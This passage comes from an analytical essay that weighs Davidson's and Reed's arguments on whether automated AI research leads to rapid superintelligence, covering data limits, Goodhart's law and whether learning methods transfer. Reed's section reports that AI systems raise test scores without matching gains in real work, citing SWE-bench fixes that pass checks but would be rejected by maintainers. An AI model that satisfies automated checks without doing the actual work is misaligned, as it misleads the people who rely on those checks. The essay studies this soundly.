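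The argument fails if the handicap from data problems grows. With Chan and colleagues' average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If data problems also became 31 per cent worse with each doubling, they would cancel the acceleration. Data problems could well get worse. A model slightly better than people can still learn from material that people can check. Two or three generations later, the demonstrations may be too difficult for anyone to check, and a mistake could pass from model to model. New methods may also resemble those in the human literature less and less.

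The handicap could also shrink as AI improves. A better AI should be better at writing examples and finding errors, and Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people. Nobody has measured whether the handicap grows or shrinks, so a constant one is a reasonable middle guess.

Losing human data might also lower r, because the estimates of r come from years when developers could improve their models by drawing on human knowledge. If a fifth of past software progress came from this source and nothing replaced it, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.96 and an r of 1.9 to about 1.5. If the share were half, both would fall below 1. Millidge, who credits most past gains to better data, would presumably put it at more than half. Davidson expects data made by AI to replace at least part of what is lost, and his conclusion depends more on how much it replaces than on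 how long any single stage takes.

### Reed's Goodhart singularity

In an essay on automating R&D, originally titled *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that even if the loop works and AI research accelerates, this wouldn't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An AI that improves itself against tests inside a data centre might keep raising its scores without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

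Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise. For example, AI did well on the American bar exam when it still lost at noughts and crosses, and long before it could do a lawyer's work. He points out that Mechanize, a start-up that sells practice tasks, describes each one as a week's work for an engineer fixing a single observed weakness. If training on some tasks made models better at everything, companies wouldn't have to buy so many tasks.

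Reed accepts that coding is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself and the internet is full of programs. To show how unusual this is, he guesses that without the internet, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make the same progress in coding. Davidson's plan to record people at work would produce about 660 million hours across 1,000 occupations, so Reed's guess for coding alone is some thirty times as large or more. Much of their disagreement comes from Reed assuming today's learning methods while Davidson assumes much better ones.

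Even coding gives some support to Goodhart's law. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and a program checks the result. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that pass. Coding has unusually good automatic checks, so the gap between such checks and human judgement is likely to be wider for a company's strategy or a political campaign.

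Reed uses Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, to illustrate his Hayekian point that people's choices create some of the facts. He spends weeks planning before he plays, and his opponents make the plan useless within five minutes. Thinking longer wouldn't help much, because he doesn't know what the others want or how they will respond. Similarly, in the board game Diplomacy, more practice against itself didn't teach the program DORA the habits of other players.

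But neither game shows that an AI would need years in the real world. A good player would learn how people play Twilight Imperium within twenty games. Some of the facts that markets create are also quick to observe. An online shop can offer two prices to thousands of customers and know within a day which one sells more. The results of building a new factory or changing how a school teaches take much longer to observe.

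Reed accepts that AI companies might create the data themselves by building factories or taking over whole industries. He counts this as support for his view, since it would be slow and expensive and would take AI out into the economy. He claims only that superintelligence will have to come through such work, not that it is impossible.

### Learning methods that carry over

Davidson answers this kind of scepticism by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either game. The Transformer began as a way to process language and now also works with images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved on the savannah, yet people use it to learn string theory. So if an AI in a data centre works out how to learn from very few examples, it could probably use the same method to learn jobs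 it has never seen.

This is a good answer to the complaint that models generalise badly, but the examples are weaker evidence about learning from little data. In both cases the method carried over to a new subject but still needed a lot of data there. AlphaZero needed millions of matches to learn each new game, and Waymo's traffic models, which work much like language models, needed far more data for their size than language models do. People are the only known general learners that need few examples. They show that such learning is possible, but not that AI researchers can soon find a method for it.

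Davidson and Reed both appeal to evolution. Davidson argues that it shows how far a learning method can transfer even when nobody was trying to make it transfer, whereas AI companies would be trying and could measure the result. They could develop a method on code and mathematics, then test it on something as different as a computer game, specialised accounting software or a government's old IT system. Reed, responding to the general idea, argues that evolution had the whole world to work with, and doubts that researchers in a data centre can tell which learning method is best without a similarly varied set of real problems.

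Davidson seems to have the stronger argument on this point, because companies can already get a wide range of digital problems, and Reed's argument doesn't require the problems to be physical. But digital tests tend to give quick, definite results, and an AI can restart them after a mistake. A method that learns well under those conditions might still struggle with a task like reorganising a department, where a manager gets one noisy result a year.

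Even a perfect learning method needs data, which is why Davidson wants to record people at work once the explosion is over. He and Reed agree that AI would have to learn outside the data centre to master most jobs. Davidson guesses that this would take about a year in competitive industries, while Reed expects a long period of trial and error throughout the economy.

Companies could already test whether learning methods transfer to new kinds of work. They could take a method developed only on code and mathematics, stop adjusting it, and count how many examples it needs to learn an unfamiliar job, such as scheduling operations in a hospital. Suppose it needs a tenth as many examples as an older method in coding. If it also needs about a tenth as many for hospital scheduling, Davidson is probably right. If it needs nearly as many as the older method, the improvement was specific to coding,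 and Reed's slow route looks more likely. The hospital would have to judge the schedules by what happened to staff and patients, because a score from another AI would not test whether Goodhart's law applies.

A similar experiment could measure the paradigm tax. Researchers could give a model only the original paper on a technique invented after its training data ended, and compare its work with that of people who had read the same paper. They could then add examples written by AI until the model caught up. Repeating this with several generations of models and techniques would show whether the number of examples needed stays the same, as Davidson's argument requires, or keeps growing.
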